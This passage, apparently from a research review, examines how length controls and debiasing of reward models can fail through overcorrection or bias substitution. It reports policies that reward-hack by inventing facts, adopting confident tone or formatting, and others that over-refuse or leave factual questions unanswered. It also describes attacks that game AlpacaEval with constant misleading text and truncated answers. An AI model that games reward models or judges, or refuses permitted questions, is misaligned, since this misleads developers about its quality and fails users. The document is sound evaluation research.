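How a policy changes under a length penalty depends on which kinds of short answer its reward model scores highly. Refusals and overconfident answers, for example, can both be short and still earn a high reward. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models for conversation on a dataset with many judgments about harmlessness, which probably made refusals more rewarding.

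Sycophancy might also increase, since agreeing with someone often takes fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had judged the author to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author's behavior were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and the post. However, the researchers found no reliable relationship between length and each model's separate yes-or-no verdict on the author.

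This association suggests that a length penalty could make a model more sycophantic, but the penalty experiment found no clear increase. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model already abandoned so many correct answers that the rate had little room to rise. That doesn't seem convincing, because the rate was 65% before training and 58% after training without a penalty. A better explanation may be that the tests measure different behaviors, with one measuring whether the model gives in when someone questions a trivia answer and the other whether it approves of how a person treated a friend.

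By contrast, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either a reward model's length bias or its sycophancy bias also became worse on the other. If verbosity and flattery increase together, discouraging verbosity might reduce flattery. Whether it does could depend on the kind of sycophancy and on how the starting model expresses it.

### Earlier attempts to remove length bias

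Length was one of the first stylistic features researchers tried to remove from reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that training on human preferences directly caused language models to write longer outputs, and that the extra length could inflate their evaluation scores. They tested several remedies, including the kind of length penalty that Miao and colleagues later used.

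Another remedy was to balance the training data so that longer responses were no longer the preferred ones more often. Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results for three datasets:

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, before → after | Change in reward model's accuracy | Win rate of the resulting policy against standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | −8.9 points | not reported |
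| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | −8.1 points | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | −6.9 points | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing nearly eliminated the correlation with length but left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, hardly better than guessing. On Stack, the reward model also lost accuracy, yet the resulting policy beat the standard one. Evidently, a reward model can agree less with the original preference labels and still produce a better policy, perhaps because some of its earlier accuracy came from scoring longer answers higher.

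On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the reward model's dependence on length, but the policy still got worse, so removing too much of the length bias can't explain the result. The reward model may have lost useful information or come to depend more on another superficial feature, but Singhal and colleagues did not measure other features that could distinguish the two.

When Bu and colleagues repeated the data-balancing method, the trained policy's responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. A GPT-4o judge preferred this policy to the standard one in 25% of comparisons, preferred the standard one in 45%, and called the rest ties. Because the responses became much shorter than the starting model's, this looks more like overcorrection than a switch to another feature, though such a switch could still have contributed.

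Length penalties in direct preference optimization have had similar results. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) added a fixed penalty per token. In one summarization setting, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%, while changes in most other settings were small. This paper too did not report whether the shorter summaries changed in tone or confidence. The older experiments therefore show that adjusting for length can hurt a policy, but they can't show how often the harm comes from bias substitution.

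### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers had already seen a similar effect in image recognition. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. For example, a classifier might recognize an object by its usual background. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that when images contained several shortcuts and a method discouraged reliance on one labeled shortcut, the classifier relied more on another that the method did not cover.

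The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes this as a general risk. It notes that researchers usually test whether a model avoids the shortcuts they know about, which doesn't establish that the model now uses meaningful features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that real data contain several shortcuts while any set of corrections covers only some of them, and that there was still no theory of when correcting one shortcut amplifies another.

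Image classifiers are a useful precedent, but the mechanism differs from that of the Gaussian example. A classifier that loses a shortcut still has to predict the labels, so it can give more weight to another feature that helps. In the Gaussian example, the reward's weight on confidence stays the same and only the policy changes.

The image result is therefore closer to what may happen when developers retrain a reward model on length-balanced data. The reward model is still trained to predict which response people preferred, so it may rely more on confidence or formatting once length no longer helps. Training a policy on that reward model could then add the second effect. In the two-feature example, if the confidence weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while the length weight fell to zero, the policy's average confidence would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 rather than to 0.5.

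## Why can a control pass its own check and still fail?

Evaluators usually check a length control by testing whether adjusted scores still rise with length on the audit data. A fitted control nearly always passes because it was fitted to remove that relationship from the same data. But a policy trained on the adjusted score writes different responses, and the same correction may do harm when applied to them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic of the audit data can reliably reveal this harm, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response.

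### Fitted on one set of responses, used on another

Suppose an evaluator uses linear regression to predict a reward model's scores from several style features, then subtracts the length term. If the evaluator repeats the regression on the adjusted scores, the length weight is exactly zero and the other weights are the same as before. This follows from algebra, whether the correction is good or bad. Testing on fresh responses from the same source guards against overfitting, but those responses don't come from the optimized policy.

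Lamparth and colleagues use an invented reward to show how much the choice of audit data can matter. The reward is $x + x^2$, where $x$ is response length in standard deviations from the starting model's average, so it falls with length among short responses and rises among longer ones. If the audit responses are of average length, the regression gives length a weight of 1, and the control subtracts this length effect. If they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the weight is about −1.4, so the subtraction adds a bonus for length.

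The check finds no remaining length weight in either case. But with the same starting model and KL penalty, training on the adjusted reward instead of the original lowers true quality by 0.10 in the first case and raises it by 0.14 in the second.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a control by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the adjusted reward. They check how average true quality changes and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the controlled one changes. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

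| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for success, because a test of overall quality would only register the improvement.

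Overcorrection can happen because the control subtracts too much, or because the feature carries real information. A developer can tell which by training policies with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If any of them beats the policy trained on the original reward, the full correction was too large. If none does, the control is probably removing something useful.

### Why audit data can't separate them

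According to the impossibility theorem, for any strength of KL penalty there are four starting models that each lead to a different outcome: success, contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. The audit data, reward model, control and definition of true quality are the same for all four.

The proof uses the same Gaussian setting as the earlier length and confidence example. The reward is now the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the control removes length. The three features are independent in the audit data. The starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their own writing.

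With $\beta = 1$, the earlier formula gives the following results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

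In the original proof, any correlation between length and confidence is positive, so confidence falls instead of rising. The argument works with either sign.

The audit data doesn't depend on the starting model, so ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them are identical in all four cases. The true quality of the audit responses is identical too, so knowing it doesn't help. Adding more response pairs or measuring more features doesn't solve the problem either, as long as the benchmark's responses stay fixed.

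This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often audit scores are misleading in practice. It also requires audit responses that differ from the starting model's. If the starting model had written them, an evaluator who knew $\beta$ could estimate the optimized policy's behavior without training it, by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$.

That works only for mild optimization. In the Gaussian setting, if training moves the policy by one standard deviation in some direction, 10,000 weighted responses give about as much information as 3,700 unweighted ones. If training moves it by three, they give about as much as one, because almost all the weight falls on a few extreme responses. A shift of three standard deviations is a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, which is less than the about 6 nats produced by best-of-N selection with a thousand draws.

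Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of rewards, which matters even when the starting model is fixed. If a control halves every reward, the reward model still ranks all responses in the same order, but the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. Most controls change the spread of rewards to some degree, and subtracting a term can increase it if that term had been partly cancelling the others. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after adjustment.

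### Measuring what the policy writes

The companion theorem shows that an evaluator can always identify the outcome by measuring average true quality and the average of every other spurious feature in the responses of both trained policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is mainly useful for deciding what to measure, and it depends heavily on its assumptions.

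The check assumes that someone has listed every spurious feature. If warmth is missing from the list, a control that makes the policy warmer but no better counts as having no effect. Passing therefore shows only that no listed feature changed. The check can also miss overuse of features that carry some real information. Because the definition treats these features as relevant to quality, it doesn't count a policy's use of them as substitution, even beyond the point where they help.

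The theorem also applies only to averages. A policy could become overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones without changing its average confidence.

True quality is the hardest to measure. An evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice test would have missed the harm in the length-penalty run described earlier.

Real measurements are noisy, so an evaluator also has to decide how large a change must be to count. Lamparth and colleagues suggest using the margin of sampling error for each feature, without correcting for the number of features tested. They accept more false alarms to miss fewer substitutions. With 20 independent features and the usual 5% threshold, at least one would appear to change by chance 64% of the time.

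### A length calibration that passed its check

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a way to remove length bias from a reward model without retraining it. They start with a large set of responses that the reward model has already scored. At each length, they fit a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length. These fits form a smooth curve of the expected score at each length. They then subtract from each response's score the expected score for its length. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

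The method assumes that, on average, the lengths of two responses don't indicate which is better. This is often false, as the earlier discussion of informativeness showed. For such cases, Huang and colleagues offer a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract.

In their own tests of 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two fixed responses the higher score. Accuracy on the benchmark rose by about 3 percentage points.

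Huang and colleagues also trained policies on preferences labelled with the calibrated scores, which is a much stronger test. The length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 model rose from 41.8% with the original reward to 51.4% with the calibrated one, and a Gemma 2 model's rose from 62.8% to 69.5%. A simple fixed length penalty achieved most of these gains, reaching 50.0% and 67.5%. The calibrated policies also lost less accuracy on eight standard benchmarks than policies trained on the original reward. But length was the only style feature they reported for these policies, so the results are compatible with contaminated success.

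### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The calibration removes the pooled correlation, which is computed across responses to all prompts. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning only compare responses to the same prompt, and the correlation among those can be very different.

Suppose a reward model scores two responses of different lengths to a factual question, and two of different lengths to a request for an essay. It gives both factual answers a 1 and both essays a 3, so length doesn't affect the score within either prompt.

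| Prompt | Length | Original score | Score expected from length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Factual question | 300 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Essay | 700 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Essay | 900 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

Across the four responses, the correlation between length and original score is 0.95, and a straight-line calibration reduces it to exactly zero. But the calibration also introduces a length bias into the selection between responses to the same prompt, which had none before. The shorter response to each prompt now scores 0.6 higher than the longer one, so a policy trained on the calibrated score would learn to write shorter responses.

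The difference between 1 and 3 was never meaningful. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit the training data equally well, and it wouldn't affect the trained policy. A pooled calibration still uses these differences between prompts as evidence about length.

### The best-of-64 experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on prompts from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write 64 responses to each prompt and fitted the calibration on some of the prompts. They then used five reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each of 512 other AlpacaEval prompts and 807 other GSM8K problems.

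On AlpacaEval, the average absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the calibration passed its check. But the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K.

The table shows each reward model's within-prompt correlation before and after calibration, along with the quality of the selected responses. The length-adjusted win rate compares responses selected by the calibrated score with those selected by the original score, so 50% means no difference.

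| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
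| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The rise in the average from 0.103 to 0.116 depends on the smallest Skywork model. Without it, the average would have fallen from 0.107 to 0.088. The changes of sign are more informative, because all three Skywork models went from scoring longer responses higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

The gap is clearest on GSM8K, where the four newer reward models had almost no length preference within prompts before calibration. Calibration raised their average absolute correlation with length from 0.02 to 0.12. It also pushed them toward longer answers, the opposite of its effect on AlpacaEval. A plausible reason is that harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores. A fit pooled across prompts would then show scores falling with length, and the calibration would add a bonus for length to compensate.

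The effect on quality was much less clear. On AlpacaEval, the calibration made the selected responses significantly worse with two reward models, significantly better with two others, and no different with the fifth. All the win rates were within 2 points of 50%. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest length preference after calibration but also the best win rate, so within-prompt correlation doesn't predict the outcome well either. The largest loss was 3.6 points of accuracy with the Allen model on GSM8K, or about 29 problems.

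Lamparth and colleagues used the calibration's standard settings for every reward model and subtracted the full curve, as Huang and colleagues had done by default. Subtracting only part of the curve might have avoided the losses.

They also compared it with a method that removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations. This method beat the original reward with four of the five models on AlpacaEval, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%, but did worse than the calibration with the Allen model, at 46.2%. Three of its developers, including Lamparth, also co-wrote the study. The method learns its direction from long and short responses to the same prompt, so one would expect it to do well on a within-prompt measure.

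These results are consistent with the large gains that Huang and colleagues found when they trained policies. Their experiments used reward models chosen for their strong length bias, whereas the newer models in the best-of-64 experiment had little length bias to correct. Calibration can help in the first case and be useless or slightly harmful in the second, even though the pooled correlation falls to almost zero in both.

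### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Some benchmarks for reward models already control for style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one when style favours the correct response (easy), is similar for both (normal), or favours the incorrect one (hard). Lamparth and colleagues note that the benchmark's top-ranked model scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The model did worse than chance on hard pairs, which its overall score of 70.1% hides.

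*RM-Bench*'s breakdown of accuracy by difficulty is much more informative than a single accuracy figure, but its pairs are fixed and differ in style only in length and Markdown. A reward model could do well on the hard pairs and still reward unwarranted confidence in responses a policy later writes. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of trained policies, but based on only four reward models.

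A larger test suggests that such benchmarks are useful but far from sufficient. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of labelling error and optimized a policy against each. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench correlated with its policy's performance at 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

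Training a reward model to do well on a benchmark can also cause errors elsewhere. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data to improve its results on parts of *RM-Bench*. Its accuracy on one set of easy safety pairs fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to the reduced weight on examples in which a long, helpful response was preferred to a short refusal. The drop was visible in this case because *RM-Bench* reports safety separately.

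AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and Arena's rankings avoid the impossibility result because they score what each model writes. AlpacaEval also refits its length control for each model. But both produce only an estimate of quality. If that estimate is accurate, it can show whether quality rose or fell, but it can't distinguish success from contaminated success, or overcorrection from harmful substitution, because neither leaderboard reports how much each model's confidence or sycophancy has changed.

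The length-controlled win rate still depends partly on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for responses of different lengths.

### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or preference training, and found that none reported the evidence needed to establish success under their definition.

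| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other spurious features were not adequately measured | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the method's effect on quality | 13 |

The five cases of falling quality need qualification. Two, including the calibration by Huang and colleagues, count only because of the best-of-64 experiment. Two others concern the same data-balancing method, which Bu and colleagues reran as a baseline for their own method. The fifth is the length penalty in direct preference optimization described earlier, where quality clearly fell in only one setting.

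The other methods may still have worked, despite the lack of proof. Twelve of the works found that their policies improved, often while writing less, and most appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. Some of the improvements could be contaminated successes, which a developer might reasonably accept if the gain is large and the side effect small.

The more serious gap is in what researchers measured. A few works tracked length or refusals in the policy's responses, but none measured expressed confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty run. One of these works found that policies refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often with its debiased reward model than with the original.

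In the best-of-64 experiment, too, Lamparth and colleagues measured the length and quality of the selected responses but not their confidence, tone or formatting, so they can't tell whether the losses came from overcorrection or from bias substitution.

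## What do deliberate perturbations and attacks reveal about a control?

A perturbation test deliberately changes the style of responses while holding content fixed, or changes content while holding style fixed, to check whether the score changes as it should. AlpacaEval's length control does fairly well on the mildest tests, since padding an answer raises its score much less than it did without the control. It does worse against deliberate manipulation. In two such tests, the length correction itself raised scores that should have stayed close to zero. A length control also does not correct for rewrites that change an answer's tone or invent facts without changing its length.

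### Asking for longer or shorter answers

Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval with the usual prompt, one that told the model to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and one that asked it to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. The last column of the table gives the share of the log-odds change from concise to verbose that the length control removed.

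| Model | Raw win rate (concise / usual / verbose) | LC win rate (concise / usual / verbose) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 98% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 42% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 42% |
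| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 | none |

The control worked very well for the baseline and Mixtral, but it removed less than half of the change for the other four models. The rankings are generally stable, as Dubois and colleagues say, with some exceptions. Mixtral ranks below the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with the usual prompt but above both when all three write concisely. A verbose Claude 2.1 also matches the older GPT-4 with its usual prompt, though Claude would have led by almost 9 points on the raw score.

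Some of the remaining change may reflect real differences in quality. Both instructions affect what a model writes as well as how much, and a concise answer can leave out something useful. Hu and colleagues found that human raters still preferred GPT-4's more detailed answers when the baseline's answers were equally long. Even a perfect control might therefore give a model different scores with the three prompts, and Mixtral's flat result could mean that the control removed a real difference in quality. This is why verbosity prompts can't show that a control is accurate, although they can reveal one that fails badly.

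### Cutting weak answers short

A developer who knows how the control works can exploit it by editing the model's answers, as well as by changing the prompt. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The edited answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Their length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on large length coefficients and 12.2% with it.

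A simplified example shows why the regression rewards this. Suppose a developer truncates 90% of a model's answers, and those answers win 1% of the time. The other 10% are as long as the baseline's and win 30% of the time, so the raw win rate is 3.9%. At equal length, the regression's prediction depends only on the model's strength, so the untruncated answers determine that strength. The length term then accounts for the gap between 30% and 1%, which is 3.75 in log-odds. When the evaluator removes the length term, the predicted win rate becomes 30% on every instruction.

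This prediction assumes that the truncated answers would have done as well as the others if they had been longer. But the developer truncated them because they were worse, so length now depends on quality.

If the penalty held the length term to 2 in log-odds instead of 3.75, the best fit would attribute more of the losses to the model itself, and the length-controlled win rate would fall to about 16%. A stronger penalty would reduce the gain further but would also weaken the correction for models that do pad their answers.

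None of the GPT-4 versions on the March 2024 leaderboard would have benefited from this attack. Their ordinary answers all had length-controlled win rates of at least 30%, so truncation would have lowered their scores even without the penalty. The weakness could matter more in training. A policy that wrote full answers when it was likely to win and very short ones when it was likely to lose would produce the same pattern, even if no one planned it.

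Dubois and colleagues ran the same tests on the length-balanced and length-normalized win rates described earlier. The table shows the normalized standard deviation of scores across the verbosity prompts and how many points truncation added to the raw 3.7%.

| Score | Variation across prompts | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 |
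| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is by far the easiest to exploit because it gives half the weight to instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline. After truncation, that group contains only a few strong answers. If those answers win 80% of the time and the rest win 1%, the balanced score is about 40%, however few strong answers there are.

The length-normalized score rescales the raw win rate as a whole, so truncated answers can't benefit from the success of the untruncated ones. Truncation only about doubled the raw rate. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression, which did better on everything except this attack. That seems right for a benchmark whose entrants mostly submit their models' ordinary answers, but resistance to manipulation should count for more in a score used as a training reward.

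### High scores for irrelevant answers

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested AlpacaEval with a "null model" that answers every instruction with the same irrelevant text, which they wrote to mislead the judge. A human rater would never prefer this text, so its win rate should have been zero.

| Entry | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant text, first version | 59.5% | 76.8% |
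| Constant text, optimized version | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Best verified model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |

The judge was responsible for most of this failure, but the length control made it worse. The control added 17 points to the first version's score and almost 10 to the second's. Zheng, Pang and colleagues attribute the increase to the text being short. The control treats shortness as a disadvantage, so when a short response wins, it raises the score to estimate how well the response would have done if it had been longer. Shortness was not a real disadvantage here, because more irrelevant text would not have answered the question any better.

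The attack worked without access to the benchmark's instructions, and similar texts also matched or beat the best models on two other automated benchmarks. Simple persuasion rarely worked on AlpacaEval, where texts that contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of the time.

Anyone who read the submission would notice the cheating, but Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that someone could make a less obvious version. During reinforcement learning, people read only a tiny fraction of the policy's outputs. Before using a control, an evaluator can at least score some constant, irrelevant responses with and without it. If the control raises their scores, it is rewarding something other than quality.

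### Rewrites that keep length fixed

Comparing equally long versions of an answer isolates the features that a length control misses.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for these features in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. The model led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. A language model proposed features that might raise the reward, based on sampled responses and their rewards. Other language models added each feature to existing responses, with instructions to change as little else as possible and keep the length about the same. The search kept the features that raised the reward most while appealing least to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then generated variations on them and repeated the process.

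The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate features in seven of them. On new prompts, the reward model gave significantly higher scores to responses with 10 of the 17 features, while the judge rated those responses significantly lower. Oddly, the reward model often gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words.

Another candidate was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official, added to answers about events that had never happened. This led Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy to test invented details more generally. Adding plausible false details to such answers raised the reward by 2.52 on average, though the judge preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 means the reward model predicts a 93% chance that people prefer the altered answer.

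The rewrites sometimes changed a response's length, so length may explain part of the reward for some features. Several published examples start from a one-sentence refusal, and one grew from 5 words to 18 when the rewriter added advice to see a mental health professional. The extra spaces are a cleaner test because they add no words.

Whether a feature raises the reward can also depend on the prompt. Across a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favored bold text but not lists. For how-to questions, it strongly favored both. An evaluator who tested only the broad mix would conclude that lists don't raise the reward.

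In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two responses and propose features that might explain why a reward model preferred one of them. A feature passed only if adding it to the lower-scoring response raised that response's reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered that one's. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those of the best trained explainers passed 41% to 48%. Some failures probably came from poor rewrites, but even plausible explanations of a reward evidently need testing.

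For one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six features that could raise the reward without improving the answer. A length control might catch some of them, such as padding, but others, such as more assertive or more formal wording, need little or no extra length. For example, changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy" makes the answer more assertive without adding words.

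The list also includes precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence", that make an answer look carefully calibrated. If both these statements and firm wording raise the reward, a regression that controls for expressed confidence with a single term could give that term a weight near zero and leave both biases in place.

Rewrites can change more than the evaluator intends. Two language-model judges gave He and colleagues' rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. But in one published example, the original response to "Why can cattle fly?" was muddled and seemed to say that cattle have wings. The rewriter made it more direct by adding a clear statement that cattle cannot fly, and the reward rose by 2.7. The edit also made the answer more accurate, so the increase can't be attributed to directness alone.

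*BiasReducer* (2026) separately estimates the changes that rewriting tends to cause regardless of which feature it is meant to change. A simpler precaution is to include neutral paraphrases, which change the wording but not the feature under test. If these also raise the reward, rewriting itself accounts for part of the effect.

He and colleagues also retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse response had one of the suspect features. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right features. The benchmark consists of fixed responses, so it does not test what a policy would learn from the retrained reward model.

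### What fixed rewrites miss

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that a feature can raise the reward in a rewrite test and still never appear in a trained policy's responses if the starting model hardly ever produces it. In their samples, 1.6% of the ordinary responses about made-up events contained an unsourced quotation from an official, and none of the ordinary responses about politics had triple spaces. If a feature present in 1.6% of responses earned 2.52 more reward, the formula for training with a KL penalty would raise its share to 17% at $\beta = 1$. A feature that the starting model never produced would remain absent, however much reward it earned.

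The opposite error is more worrying, because training can find features that nobody thought to test. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies on small reward models from the same families. They used two stronger reward models to estimate how much of the responses' reward was unjustified. They then used fixed rules to remove eight stylistic habits from the trained policies' responses, including formatting, repeated sentences, disclaimers and lists of resources. Together, these habits explained only 6% to 30% of the increase in unjustified reward. Longer responses were associated with 14% to 30% of the increase, which partly overlaps with the share explained by formatting.

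The importance of a feature also changed during training. When the policy and the reward model both came from the Qwen family, formatting accounted for −20% of the increase in unjustified reward after 100 steps, so removing it made the increase larger. After 600 steps, it accounted for 35%. Formatting had no such effect under best-of-N selection with up to 256 draws. An evaluator who tested formatting early in training, or only on best-of-N responses, would have thought it harmless.

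Wang, Du and colleagues also found changes that no formatting rule could detect. They asked the policies about roughly 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns. The Qwen and Llama policies invented details 83% and 95% of the time before training, and 97% and 100% of the time after training on the Qwen reward model.

Training on the Llama reward model, by contrast, made the two policies invent details much less often, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Counting only invented details would have made this training look like a success.

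Sycophancy did not increase, although a rewrite test could easily have flagged it as a serious bias. Responses that adopted a user's wrong suggestion received much more reward than the stronger models' judgments justified. But the reward models used in training gave these responses about the same reward as others, so the policy had no incentive to become more or less sycophantic. To predict whether training will increase a feature, an evaluator needs to know whether the feature raises the reward, and a gap between the reward and true quality doesn't establish this.

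These experiments used policies with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the measure of justified reward was imperfect. One of the two stronger reward models was the Skywork model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had found to favor invented details, so the figures for unjustified reward may understate the problem of invention.

Wang, Du and colleagues also trained the Qwen policy with a length penalty. They had tuned the penalty in 150-step trial runs to keep responses within 4% of their original length of about 218 tokens, but after 600 steps responses had shrunk to 152 tokens. Judges preferred this policy to the starting model in 60.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for the policy trained without a penalty. Only two runs used the penalty, and the judges may have had some preference for longer answers. But the penalty clearly did not keep length stable as training continued.

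### A protocol for testing a control

A better test has to include optimization. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend this, because they proved that audit data alone can't distinguish success from bias substitution or overcorrection. The protocol below combines their recommendations with lessons from the experiments above.

1. Before the test, the evaluator lists the uncontrolled features to measure, chooses a measure of quality and decides how large a change will count. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The evaluator should also track formatting, unanswered questions and invented facts.
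2. The evaluator optimizes the same starting policy twice, once against the original score and once against the controlled score. Best-of-N selection is a cheap first step, followed by a short reinforcement-learning run. The evaluator also reports the standard deviation of the rewards and how far each policy moved from the starting model.
3. On new prompts, the evaluator measures every listed feature in both policies' responses. The measure of quality should be independent of both scores, such as questions with known answers or human raters whose votes did not help to fit the control.
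4. The evaluator repeats the test with a second starting policy from a different model family, because the same control can succeed with one policy and fail with another.
5. Finally, the evaluator looks for differences between the two sets of responses that were not on the list, adds them and tests again on new prompts.

Best-of-N selection can show that a control is harmful but not that it is safe. Even with 256 draws, it moves the policy by at most about 4.5 nats, and it did not reveal the formatting problem that Wang, Du and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

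The fifth step could apply an automated search like Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's to the trained policies' responses. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model itself to search for responses it scores wrongly. They also check the corrected reward model under best-of-N selection and two kinds of training.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in invented facts from 10% to 15% of responses, the test needs about 700 responses from each policy. It also needs several training runs, since a single run may go unusually well or badly by chance. Even then, a good result covers only the features that the evaluator measured.

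### A test for rated moral arguments

Suppose a website asks people to compare moral arguments written by different models and publishes a length-controlled ranking. An evaluator wants to know whether the ranking rewards good reasoning or an assured tone and impressive sources. Moral arguments rarely have an answer key, so the evaluator can't check which models are right.

The first stage uses fixed rewrites. The evaluator collects 200 arguments, identifies the premises and conclusion of each, and prepares several versions with the same number of tokens. Raters then compare each version with the plain one.

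| Version | Change from the plain version | How a good score should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | "I think she should keep the promise" becomes "Quite clearly she must keep the promise" | No change, or a fall if the question is contested |
| Invented source | "As people often say after such a betrayal" becomes "As Harmon's 2019 survey of 900 tenants found" | Fall |
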